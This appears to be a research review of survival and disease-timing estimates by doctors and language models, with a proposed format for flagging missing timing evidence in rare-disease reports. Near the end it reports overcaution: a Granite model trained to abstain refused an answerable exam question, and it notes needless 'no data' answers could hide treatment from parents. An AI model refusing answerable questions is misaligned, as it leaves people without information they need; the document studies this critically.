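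Before the outcomes were known, the oncologists had estimated how long the worst-off 10%, the typical patient and the best-off 10% of similar patients would live. These estimates were well calibrated. Half of the patients lived at least as long as the typical estimate, 10% died before the worst-case time, and 17% outlived the best-case time. Yet only 29% of the typical estimates were within a third of the patient's actual survival. So an oncologist's estimates can be accurate for a group but far off for most of the patients in it. The results may overstate the oncologists' accuracy, because they recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, probably the more straightforward ones.

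Stockler and colleagues recommended giving patients ranges calculated from the median. Belinda Kiely, an oncologist at the University of Sydney, later worked with Stockler and others on a version with slightly different multiples, 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 3, which they tested on survival curves from clinical trials. For a median of 12 months, the ranges are:

| Scenario | Constant risk | 2005 multiples | Later multiples |
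|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (a tenth of patients) | under 1.8 months | under 2 months | under 3 months |
| Typical (the middle half) | 5 to 24 months | 6 to 24 months | 6 to 24 months |
| Best case (a tenth of patients) | over 40 months | over 36 to 48 months | over 36 months |

If the risk of death were constant over time, 16% of patients would die within a quarter of the median survival time, so the later multiples imply fewer early deaths. This may be because trials often exclude the sickest patients.

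According to the cancer news site ecancer, Kiely considers the three ranges more accurate and more helpful than a single median for women with advanced breast cancer. The ranges are wide because survival varies widely.

### Where constant risk fails

The multiples depend on the shape of the survival curve. In a mixed group, the average risk of death falls over time because the patients at highest risk die first. Suppose half of a group has a median survival of 6 months and the other half 24 months, and each patient's risk stays constant. After two years, 6% of the first half and 50% of the second are alive, so eight out of nine survivors come from the longer-lived half and the group's average risk is lower than it was at the start.

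Something similar happens when a treatment works very well for only some patients. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* (Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the later multiples on 15 trials with 8,025 patients, counting an estimate as accurate if it was between 0.66 and 1.33 times the true value. A quarter of the median survival was an accurate worst-case estimate in four of the five groups given targeted drugs, but in none of the ten immunotherapy groups that had reached their median.

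Among patients whose first treatment was a single immunotherapy drug, median survival was 36.5 months. A quarter of that is about nine months, but a tenth of the patients had died by 4.4 months on average. One-sixth of the median was a better estimate of that time, and was accurate in 60% of the immunotherapy groups. For these patients, Smith-Uffen and colleagues suggest giving the percentages alive after one, two and five years instead of multiples of the median.

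In a progressive disease whose patients resemble one another, the cancer multiples instead give too wide a range, because few patients die early and many then reach the same point at around the same age. In ANCHOVY, the study of untreated infants with SMA type 1 described earlier, the median was 7.3 months, so half to double the median would be 3.7 to 14.6 months. The middle half of the infants died or needed permanent ventilation between 5.9 and 10.5 months, a range less than half as wide.

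Many rare genetic diseases probably follow curves closer to ANCHOVY's than to constant risk, so a model should not apply the cancer multiples to them without checking. If a model invents a median of ten years, the range it calculates from the multiples, "five to twenty years", has no evidence behind it either.

### How accurate doctors are

Any test of a language model's survival estimates needs a human comparison. The best-known study of doctors' survival estimates is *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000). Christakis and Lamont telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago, asked for their best guess at how long each patient would live, and compared the answers with the dates of death. The analysis covered 343 doctors and 468 patients, who lived for a median of 24 days.

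Only 20% of the predictions were within a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. The average exaggerates the typical error, because a guess of 30 days for someone who dies the next day counts as a factor of 30. In a commentary published with the study, the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes noted that halving every prediction would have improved accuracy only slightly.

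The longer a doctor had known a patient, the more likely the prediction was to be wrong. The doctors gave these estimates privately to researchers, so their optimism can't have been an attempt to spare the patients' feelings. Christakis and Lamont suggest asking for a second opinion from an experienced doctor who is less personally invested.

Later studies found very different levels of accuracy, partly because researchers asked different questions. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covered 42 studies. When clinicians chose from a list of survival periods, they were right between 23% and 78% of the time. When they gave a number, the typical prediction ranged from 86 days too short in one study to 93 days too long in another. No profession or specialty was consistently more accurate than the others.

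A larger and more recent study is more encouraging. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) collected predictions for 1,833 people with advanced cancer in England and Wales. A doctor and a nurse agreed on whether each patient would live for days, weeks or months, and were right 61.9% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right a third of the time. When doctors chose among ten narrower periods, mostly one or two weeks long, they were right only 32.3% of the time.

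The doctors' percentage estimates were much more accurate on average. They gave patients a mean 58.2% chance of surviving for 30 days, and 60.3% survived. But they identified only 94 of the 251 patients who died within a week.

*Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, a study of urgent care records, also found 62% agreement between predicted and actual survival periods. Overestimates (23%) were more common than underestimates (15%). In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, however, doctors and nurses in intensive care were too pessimistic. When they put the chance of survival at 60% or less, the actual survival rate was about 20 percentage points higher than they predicted.

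### Language models' survival estimates

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw et al., 2026) tested a July 2026 version of GPT-5.6-Sol against the real outcomes of 23,218 patients with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. The model received a short description drawn from each patient's records and estimated the patient's chance of being alive at half-year intervals up to ten years. About 5,000 of the patients came from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, and the rest from Providence, an American hospital network whose records are private.

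The researchers compared the results with random survival forests, statistical models that they trained separately for each cancer and each dataset. GPT-5.6-Sol received no such training. The paper highlights these average errors in predicted survival time:

| Cancer and dataset | GPT-5.6-Sol | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 years | 6.58 years |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 2.93 years | 2.77 years |
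| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 years | 2.16 years |
| Colorectal, Providence | 7.71 years | 6.54 years |

GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose model, did better than the trained model on prostate cancer and came close on pancreatic and lung cancer. It did about as well on the private records as on the public ones, so it is unlikely to have simply memorised the patients.

An average error of two or three years is still large for someone with lung or pancreatic cancer. For comparison, a forest that used only age, sex, race and smoking history ranked the MSK-CHORD lung cancer patients barely better than chance, and its average error was 3.34 years. GPT-5.6-Sol's average error of 2.35 years is clearly better, but still much too large for an individual prognosis.

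The errors in years also depend on the researchers' estimates of when patients who were still alive would die. Those estimates extended up to 30 years ahead, but GPT-5.6-Sol's stopped at ten years, which probably inflates its errors for cancers with many long-term survivors.

The model was biased towards pessimism. Its average survival curves were close to the real ones for the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence, but tended to fall too low after that. The ten-year limit can't explain this, because the curves compare the same dates. The hospice doctors were too optimistic, but their patients were within weeks of death. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues did not ask doctors about the cancer patients, so it is unclear whether the model or doctors would have done better.

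GPT-5.6-Sol ranked patients by risk less accurately than the trained models did for every cancer in both datasets. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its error in years was smaller than the trained model's, but its concordance was lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.82.

GPT-5.6-Sol also failed all ten calibration tests, one for each cancer in each dataset, while the trained models passed six. The paper's discussion describes GPT-5.6-Sol as well calibrated for two cancers in Providence, which contradicts the paper's own table. If a model's survival curves are calibrated, about a tenth of patients die while their own predicted curve falls from 100% to 90%, another tenth while it falls from 90% to 80%, and so on. With thousands of patients, the test can detect small departures from calibration, so a failure doesn't show how far off the predicted percentages were.

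Five of the eight researchers work for Microsoft, which provides OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

### Results for other diseases and older models

In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* (2025), GPT-4, a model from 2023, estimated each patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a stroke. Its estimates averaged 55.1% for patients who died and 31.5% for those who survived. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, was 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two models built specifically to predict deaths after stroke scored 0.70 and 0.77 on the same patients. However, few patients died, and an AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, not whether its percentages are right.

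Models did much worse on the progression of liver cancer. *Traditional Cox regression outperforms large language models in predicting long-term progression*, published in January 2026, tested three models on whether the disease would get worse within one, two or three years. These are their AUCs in the validation group:

| Model | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
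| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. The exception is DeepSeek-R1 at 36 months, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.72 to 1.00. A conventional statistical model did better than all three language models at every time point in this group.

Predicting whether something will happen is also easier than predicting when. A 2025 review, *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo predicted deaths fairly well from medical notes. Its predictions of the length of intensive care stays were off by 1.1 days on average, the same average error as a simple baseline that ignored the notes. Studies of predicted ages and durations should always include such a baseline, because a small error may only mean that most patients have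 similar ages or durations.

The same model can also give different answers about the same patient. In *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy*, researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o three times whether each patient would survive to leave hospital after surgery for a severe stroke. Depending on the model and set-up, the three answers differed for 18% to 30% of patients. GPT-5.6-Sol was much more consistent, with estimates for the same patient typically varying by about three months. That consistency makes its estimates easier to test, but they could still be wrong.

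Some studies score the writing instead of the prediction. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, published in June 2026, DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 scored higher than physicians for the prognosis sections of notes on patients with acute poisoning. The researchers think the models may have covered more points. The ratings don't show whether the patients' outcomes matched the notes.

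All of these studies covered conditions with many patients and a large literature, so their results can't show how well a model would predict survival in a disease with 20 published cases.

### Models trained on dated health records

Another approach is to train a model directly on the dates of people's diagnoses. Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues published in 2025, adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model. Its input is a person's sequence of diagnoses, each with the age at which it was first recorded, along with their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. It predicts the next diagnosis or death, and when it will happen, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text.

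It does this by assigning a rate to each of 1,256 diagnoses and to death. Suppose the yearly rates for one person are 0.20 for high blood pressure, 0.08 for diabetes and 0.12 for everything else, which adds up to 0.40. The chance that a given event comes next is its share of the total:

chance that high blood pressure comes next = 0.20 / 0.40 = 50%

The waiting time follows the same constant-risk curve as the survival example:

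median wait for the next event = 0.693 / 0.40 = 1.7 years

To simulate a future, the software draws a random waiting time for each possible event and keeps the event that comes first. It adds that event to the history, recalculates all the rates and repeats. Risks change with age even when nothing happens, so the researchers inserted "no event" markers into the histories, about one every five years. The software therefore assumes constant rates only for short periods, which avoids the main weakness of applying a constant risk to a whole life.

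The researchers trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 UK Biobank participants, validated it on another 100,639, and then tested it on 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it. The average AUC across diseases was 0.76 in the UK validation group, and 0.70 for predictions made ten years ahead. In a stricter test, where the model predicted diagnoses in a later year, the average AUC was 0.69 in the UK and 0.67 in Denmark, so most of the model's predictive performance carried over to another country.

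Like the Sydney oncologists, Delphi-2M was much more accurate for groups than for individuals. It was well calibrated, with predicted rates that closely matched how often people in each five-year age group received each diagnosis. To test its forecasts for individuals, the researchers simulated the future of about 63,600 people from the age of 60. They found that 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and less than 14% after 20 years. Predictions based only on age and sex were correct 12% to 13% of the time.

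Some of what the model learned reflects how the data were collected. Participants had different kinds of records, and for diseases found only in hospital records, the predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. Part of that difference is real, since ill people go to hospital, but part is an artefact of missing records.

Several features make Delphi-2M unsuitable for most rare diseases:

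- **Broad codes.** It uses the first three characters of ICD-10, an international system of diagnosis codes. The code G12 covers both SMA type 1, which begins in infancy, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which usually begins in later adulthood.
- **Few patients.** A disease that affects 1 in 100,000 people would have about four patients in the training data. The later-year tests covered only diseases with at least 25 cases.
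- **Adult recruits.** Nobody who died of a genetic disease in childhood could join UK Biobank.
- **Dates of diagnosis.** The model learns when doctors recorded a disease, not when it began.

A newer approach combines a language model with a model trained on patient records. In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, published in July 2026, a language model extracted facts from the notes of people with lung cancer, and a random survival forest made the predictions. Concordance rose from 0.64 with tumour stage alone to 0.72. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could instead get its numbers from a model like Delphi-2M. Both designs use a predictive model that researchers can test against outcomes, but training it for a rare disease still requires enough dated records.

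### What people do with a prognosis

Patients ask for a prognosis because they have decisions to make. UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000) reported that oncologists heard "How long have I got?" about 100 times a year.

Many of the decisions concern treatment and care near the end of life. According to *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, patients who understand their life expectancy are less likely to choose futile treatment, are more likely to accept palliative care early, and have a better quality of life at the end. These are associations, and people who are ready to talk about dying may differ from others in ways that affect their choices.

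An estimate can also determine what care a patient is entitled to. In the Netherlands, patients qualified for a package of end-of-life care if a doctor expected them to live less than 90 days. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* found that 87.6% of those who received it died within about three months. The upper limit was usually correct, but it gave a poor idea of how soon death would come. Half died within 15 days, which left little time to benefit from the care.

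Wrong estimates do harm whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic. In another commentary published with Christakis and Lamont's study, Julia Smith, a hospice doctor, described a woman with advanced breast cancer who was admitted to hospital with bleeding. Smith was optimistic and didn't want to frighten her, so they did not discuss resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock and was taken to intensive care, and her husband was angry that she had received such treatment. Tschanz, Khan and Bruera (2024), in *Case report*, describe the reverse case, a 50-year-old with advanced melanoma who moved to a palliative care unit to die, then improved and returned to the care of the cancer team.

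For people with genetic diseases, timelines can affect decisions decades earlier. A complication's usual age at onset can determine when screening starts, so parents who trust an invented age range of 15 to 20 might put off a heart scan their child needs at 10. Adults who carry a disease-causing variant may use the expected age at onset to decide whether to have children. In the prion disease example, E200K carriers who relied on the older data would have planned for a life more than a decade too short.

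Doctors' judgements, not chatbots, caused the harm in the two hospital cases. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that a model's inaccurate or poorly explained estimates could harm patients psychologically, and that insurers could use such estimates to deny care. Their study tested predictions against medical records, so it did not measure either effect.

Its results may also be better than a patient would get at home. The instructions asked GPT-5.6-Sol for a probability at each date, and the descriptions it was given could include the cancer's stage, where it had spread and genetic test results. A patient may not know most of these details. When the researchers gave the model only the age, sex, race and smoking history of people with lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, it still produced a full ten-year survival curve for each person, but its concordance fell from 0.72 to 0.52, barely above chance.

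## How to report that timing evidence is missing

A model's survival curve can look precise even when it is based on very little information. An answer about a rare disease can mislead in the same way unless it includes a gap flag, a statement of what timing evidence is missing and why.

A model that answers "I don't know when the seizures begin" is abstaining. A gap flag also describes what evidence exists and what it lacks, as in "Four case reports describe seizures in this disease, but none gives the age at the first seizure." A doctor who reads this could write to the people who published the reports and ask for the ages.

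### Six reasons an age can be unknown

The word "unknown" can conceal at least six different situations, and each calls for its own wording.

| Situation | Example | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has studied it | Life at 30 after early treatment for SMA type 1 | "Nobody can know this yet. Most of the first children treated in infancy are about ten years old or younger." |
| Studies may exist, but this search did not find them | Age at first seizure in a disease with a scattered literature | "A PubMed search on 18 August 2026 found no ages. It may have missed some studies." |
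| Too few cases | Three children with first symptoms at 14, 20 and 31 months | "Three children are known, with first symptoms at 14, 20 and 31 months. Other children could fall outside these ages." |
| Studies conflict | Death or permanent ventilation in untreated SMA type 1b | "Three studies give medians of about 7, 8 and 15 months. They covered different groups of infants." |
| Evidence only from a related disease | Heart disease in a rare subtype of Noonan syndrome | "No ages are available for this subtype. The following advice is for Noonan syndrome in general." |
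| Evidence from before current treatment | Survival in SMA type 1 | "These ages are for infants who did not receive the drugs now in use." |

A search that finds nothing can't prove that no study exists, because it may have missed one. "Nobody has studied this" is safe to say only with a further reason, such as a treatment too new for anyone to have grown up with it, or a thorough review that looked for studies and found none.

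Two pages from the Monarch Initiative show that a single search can miss a relevant patient. Falcon's August 2026 report on Noonan syndrome 6, the form caused by variants in the gene *NRAS*, lists two patients with possible tumours, one with a blood disorder resembling leukaemia and the other with a brain lesion. The Monarch Initiative database entry on the same disease also cites a patient with embryonal rhabdomyosarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, whom Falcon's report leaves out. The report could therefore have correctly said "this search found no patient with a confirmed solid cancer", but not "no patient has had a solid cancer".

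When studies conflict, readers need to know what the disagreement is about. Studies of Noonan syndrome 6 disagree about cancer risk. Ekvall, Wilbe and colleagues (2015), in *Mutation in NRAS in familial Noonan syndrome*, described a woman and her father who both had the syndrome, neither of whom had developed juvenile myelomonocytic leukaemia, a rare blood cancer of early childhood. Taking earlier cases into account, the researchers suggested that the risk is the same as in other forms of Noonan syndrome. The rhabdomyosarcoma case report suggests a higher risk for variants at certain positions in the gene. *Noonan Syndrome, Cancer Risk, and Growth Hormone Treatment* (2025) finds no relationship between variant and outcome that would allow a precise prediction.

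These conclusions all rest on very few patients. By the earlier formula, finding no leukaemia in two people is compatible with a risk as high as 78%. The best wording is that the risk may depend on the variant, but too few people have been followed for long enough to tell.

Several reasons can apply at once. If a disease has only three published cases, all from before the current treatment, the gap flag should list both the small number of cases and the change in treatment.

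### A format for each milestone

A disease description usually combines evidence of very different quality in one paragraph. Giving each milestone its own entry prevents a well-studied age from lending credibility to a poorly studied one. The entry needs these fields:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Window | The ages or durations, and whether they are a full range, a middle half or a range for the median. "No data" is a valid entry. |
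| Population | The disease and subtype, how doctors found the patients, and how old the patients were when last seen |
| Number of cases | People with a known age for this milestone, people who had not reached it, and the number of families |
| Study type | Registry, cohort study, case series, single case or expert opinion |
| Date | When the patients were observed and when the study appeared, or the date of the search if it found nothing |
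| Treatment status | Untreated, treated (with what, and from what age), mixed or not stated |
| Source | The PMID and the sentence that contains the age |
| Gap | Any of the six reasons that apply |

The number of cases should include only patients whose age at the milestone is known, because a series of 19 patients may contain only one. The number also needs a source, because published totals can conflict. *Molecular Advances in Juvenile Myelomonocytic Leukemia and Associated RASopathy* gives fewer than 30 reported *NRAS* cases, but the 2017 series of 19 people had already brought the total to 37. The review may have counted differently, or its figure may be out of date.

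"No data" has to be an explicit entry, because a blank field could mean either that a search found nothing or that no curator has checked. It also has to be separate from "does not occur", which is a claim about patients and needs its own evidence. The Monarch Initiative's template puts "not available" and "not applicable" in the same instruction, so an agent could easily confuse them.

The format fits well with the GRADE scale, which also rates the certainty of evidence one outcome at a time, as high, moderate, low or very low. For questions about the course of a disease, evidence from cohort studies starts at high. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or publication bias.

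Four of the six gaps correspond to one of these problems. Too few cases make the evidence imprecise, and conflicting studies make it inconsistent. Evidence from a related disease is indirect, and so is evidence from before current treatment if the patient will receive that treatment. The older evidence is direct for a child who can't get the drugs, so the same study can deserve a higher rating for one family than for another.

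If nobody has studied a milestone, or a search has found nothing, there is no evidence to rate. "Very low certainty" would be misleading because it implies that some evidence exists. A GRADE level also can't replace the gap flag, because a doctor can't tell from "low certainty" alone whether the problem is too few patients or a change in treatment.

### Timing in the Noonan syndrome 6 report

Falcon's report, which is on a Monarch Initiative page, is a good test of the format because its main source is one small study, the 2017 series. The table compares the report's main timing statements with that study.

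| Timing in Falcon's report | Evidence in the 2017 series | Does it support the timing? |
|---|---|---|
| The disease begins before or at birth | Abnormalities before birth in 69%, suggestive facial features in everyone assessed | Yes |
| Thickening of the heart muscle is "congenital or early childhood" | Present in 35%, with no age range for when it began | Not the upper limit |
| Short stature and learning difficulties become clearer during childhood | How common both are, but not when they became clear | No, though it is plausible |
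| One child had her breathing tube removed at 20 months | The same | Yes, for one child |
| A blood disorder resembling leukaemia may stay stable or resolve | One infant, stable from 3 to 11 months of age | Only the stability, over eight months |
| Critical periods are before birth, infancy, early childhood and the move to adult care | Nothing cited | No |
| Some people survive into adulthood | The oldest person was 50 | Yes |
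| Severe fluid build-up can be fatal before or just after birth | One death at 22 weeks of pregnancy and one on the first day of life | Yes |

Most of the specific ages are accurate. The report's weakest timing statement, on critical periods, has no citation. It also covers most of life up to adulthood, so it does little to help a family decide when to act. Falcon may have listed critical periods only because the template calls for them.

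The age range for heart disease could do more harm. Parents who read "congenital or early childhood" might conclude that a child with a normal scan at six is no longer at risk. The series doesn't support that conclusion, and the Monarch Initiative's database entry recommends continued scans because heart disease may appear after infancy. That advice comes from Noonan syndrome in general, and the entry labels the source of the advice as indirect.

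Falcon's report flags many gaps well. Besides the lack of reliable survival figures, it states that the frequency of the disease and its response to treatment are unknown. It gives a roughly eightfold risk of childhood cancer for Noonan syndrome as a whole, and states that the risk for the *NRAS* form is unknown. For quality of life, it states only that the search found no studies. The same wording would have been safer for survival, because the search missed at least one relevant case report.

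The report doesn't point out how young the patients were. Their median age was 7.1 years, so about half could provide no evidence about anything that begins after that age. The problem is worse for the four patients with variants at Gly12, a position in the NRAS protein where changes are common in tumours. One died before birth, and the other three were 11 months, 21 months and five and a half years old at their last reported evaluation. The 50-year-old patient had a different variant, so that patient's survival is little evidence about the future of a child with a Gly12 variant.

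The curated entry has a section with eight records of unresolved questions. Each record gives the reason a question is open and cites evidence, and some include a proposed study. One proposal is for an international registry to measure cancer risk by variant, recording how many years each person was observed. But none of the records covers when a symptom begins or how long people live, so the entry has no gap flag for the questions a family is most likely to ask.

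### One passage rewritten

Part 8 of Falcon's report moves within a few sentences from a child whose breathing tube came out at 20 months to heart disease that "varies" and then to the critical periods. In the format, these become three entries:

| Field | Thickened heart muscle begins | Breathing tube removed | Critical period for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | No data | 20 months in one child, no range | No data |
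| Population | People with *NRAS* variants, in a series aged 3 months to 50 years | A girl with a Gly12 variant and severe problems from birth | None |
| Number of cases | 6 of 17 had the condition, with no list of ages at onset | 1 | 0 |
| Study type | Case series | One case within the series | None |
| Date | Published 2017 | Published 2017 | Searched 18 August 2026 |
| Treatment status | Not stated | Feeding tube and breathing support | None |
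| Source | PMID 28594414 | PMID 28594414 | None |
| Gap | Not found by this search | Too few cases | Not found by this search |

Researchers might be able to fill in the heart entry without new patients, because doctors examined the six people with thickened heart muscle and some of the ages may be in their medical records. The share of patients affected is also imprecise. Six out of 17 is 35%, but the 95% confidence interval is 14% to 62%, and that assumes the 17 are typical of everyone with the disease.

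The treatment and date fields may soon matter more. Falcon's report lists a trial of trametinib, which blocks part of the overactive signalling in these diseases. The trial began in August 2024, with a planned enrolment of about 40 patients under 18 who have thickened heart muscle. If the drug works, the 2017 series will predate current treatment, and a dated entry will make that easy to spot.

A family needs sentences instead of a table. The heart entry could read:

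> In one study, 6 of 17 people with Noonan syndrome 6 had thickened heart muscle. The study doesn't report the age when the thickening began, so a normal scan now can't rule it out later. For children under five with any form of Noonan syndrome, guidance recommends a heart check at least once a year, even if the first is normal. Your cardiologist can advise how often to continue after that.

This version contains no onset window, but it still tells parents what to do next.

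### The argument for withholding unsupported windows

The argument for leaving unsupported time windows out of a model's answers is that readers can't tell them from supported ones and act on them. This argument holds only if acting on an unsupported window does more harm than having no window at all, a premise that people often leave unstated.

That premise is plausible for heart disease, where a false upper age could end the scans too early. It is less plausible when a guess draws on a real pattern, such as the usual onset in related diseases. But if the answer states that basis, it presents the guess as evidence from related diseases rather than a finding about the disease in question.

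Families have to plan whether or not timing evidence exists, but many plans don't require an onset age. Parents can follow a schedule of checks without knowing when a problem is likely to begin. For Noonan syndrome, for example, the consensus guidance quoted in the Monarch Initiative entry recommends examining children for an enlarged liver or spleen every three months until the age of one, and then at routine visits until five. The guidance is for all forms of Noonan syndrome, and nobody has tested whether it benefits people with the *NRAS* form, but families can still follow it while the risk is unknown.

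Other decisions, such as whether to have another child, depend on what may happen and when. Withholding everything would leave families facing these decisions worse off, because they can still use individual cases. For Noonan syndrome 6, these range from a death before birth to a person aged 50. Listing such cases shows how much the disease varies without implying that anyone knows its typical course.

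Some people also argue that a wide, clearly labelled range is better than silence, which depends on where the range comes from. "The three known children had their first symptoms between 14 and 31 months" is supported because it claims only what happened to three children. A range that a model has widened to be safe is still unsupported. It may also be useless, since "between birth and 18 years" wouldn't help anyone choose a date for a scan. The argument for withholding therefore applies to ranges that nobody can trace to patients, not to honest reports of a few cases.

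The objection about disclaimers is harder to answer. If every response ends with "consult your doctor", readers may stop noticing it and remember only the ages. That would favour leaving out a doubtful window over labelling it. Unlike a routine disclaimer, a gap flag is specific to one milestone and can replace the age, so there is no number to remember.

Experiments could test whether readers respond as intended. Researchers could randomly assign parents to read a time window alone, the window with a general disclaimer, the window with its number of cases, or a statement that timing evidence is missing, with a schedule of checks. They would then ask the parents when they would book a heart scan. Asking only whether parents trusted the answer would not be enough, because a parent could trust the statement about missing evidence less and still make a better decision.

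### Whether models abstain when they should

Withholding works only if models can recognise when evidence is missing. In *CLEAR* (May 2026), Guo, Yan and colleagues tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions from which they had removed the right answer. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2; OpenAI has since released newer ones. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), US licensing exams (MedQA) and difficult real cases published by the JAMA medical journals.

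The researchers replaced the right answer with one of three ways to abstain, and the wording of that option greatly affected how often it was chosen. On the JAMA cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" in 25% of cases, and "I need assistance" in 20%. A model picking at random among the four options would abstain 25% of the time.

Part of this drop may occur because "I don't know" is a poor description of having correctly ruled out all three answers. But choosing an answer that is definitely wrong is worse, and GPT-5.2 did so in about three-quarters of these cases.

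In another test, the models could choose either "None of the above" or "I don't know", alongside the three wrong answers. The instructions were to choose the first if they could rule out every answer and the second if they were unsure. These are the averages for the 17 models:

| Questions | Chose "I don't know" | Chose "None of the above" | Chose a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 8% | 29% | 63% |
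| MedQA | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| JAMA cases | 5% | 24% | 71% |

Three of the five options were wrong, so random choices would have been wrong 60% of the time. The average model was wrong more often than that on two of the three sets. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases.

Guo and colleagues also report that just adding an "I don't know" option can increase the number of wrong answers, but the evidence is mixed. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its share of wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. When it reasoned step by step, the share fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. GPT-5.2 answered 400 questions from each set, so a change of 3 points is only 12 questions and could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the option rarely helped, since only 4 of the 17 models shifted towards "I don't know" as the researchers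 expected.

The paper's discussion describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of all the models. That contradicts the paper's results for "None of the above", which GPT-5.2 chose more often than GPT-4o (about 50% compared with 30%) and more often than several smaller models that scored below chance. The description may refer only to how rarely GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know".

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, are more positive about letting models abstain. They compared four versions of each question: the original, one with an option to abstain, one with key facts removed, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction. They used 30% of the questions to set a threshold so that, on the rest, the answers a model rated above it would include the right one at least 90% of the time. A model needs more answers to reach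 90% when it is less certain, sometimes three or four instead of one.

Adding the option to abstain increased most models' uncertainty far more than removing key facts did. GPT-4.1 was one of the exceptions, since the option did not always increase its uncertainty. Using larger models, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning made little consistent difference.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that explicit options to abstain make models safer. But simply adding an option can enlarge the set of plausible answers, and a model can't choose to abstain if the question doesn't allow it. The small effect of removing key facts is more worrying, because a model that detects missing evidence should become much less certain when the facts it needs are removed. If its caution depends mainly on the options it is given, a prompt that permits "no data" could produce more abstentions without concentrating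 them in the cases where evidence is missing.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which may make models more likely to pick an answer. In the earlier test on invented bacteria, where the prompt allowed "NA", GPT-5 almost never guessed. A form for disease milestones is more like that test than a multiple-choice exam. But real diseases are harder, because a model has to recognise that one particular age is missing for a familiar disease.

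Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain on questions that have answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the model Granite that was rewarded for abstaining when unsure. One exam question asked what a vaccine vial monitor, a label that changes colour with heat, indicates. The model chose "I Don't Know" on the grounds that the question lacked context. The paper presents this as a success, but the exam has a correct answer. The question is vague enough that some doubt is reasonable, and one example isn't enough to tell how often the training makes a model abstain when it should answer.

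A needless abstention in a disease timeline can do serious harm. A parent who reads "no data" about SMA type 1 might never learn that treatment exists and works best early. A test of abstention should therefore mix milestones that have good registry data with milestones that have none, and report both how often the model gives a time window without evidence and how often it reports "no data" when evidence exists. The second rate would expose a model that always answered "no data", which would score perfectly on the first.
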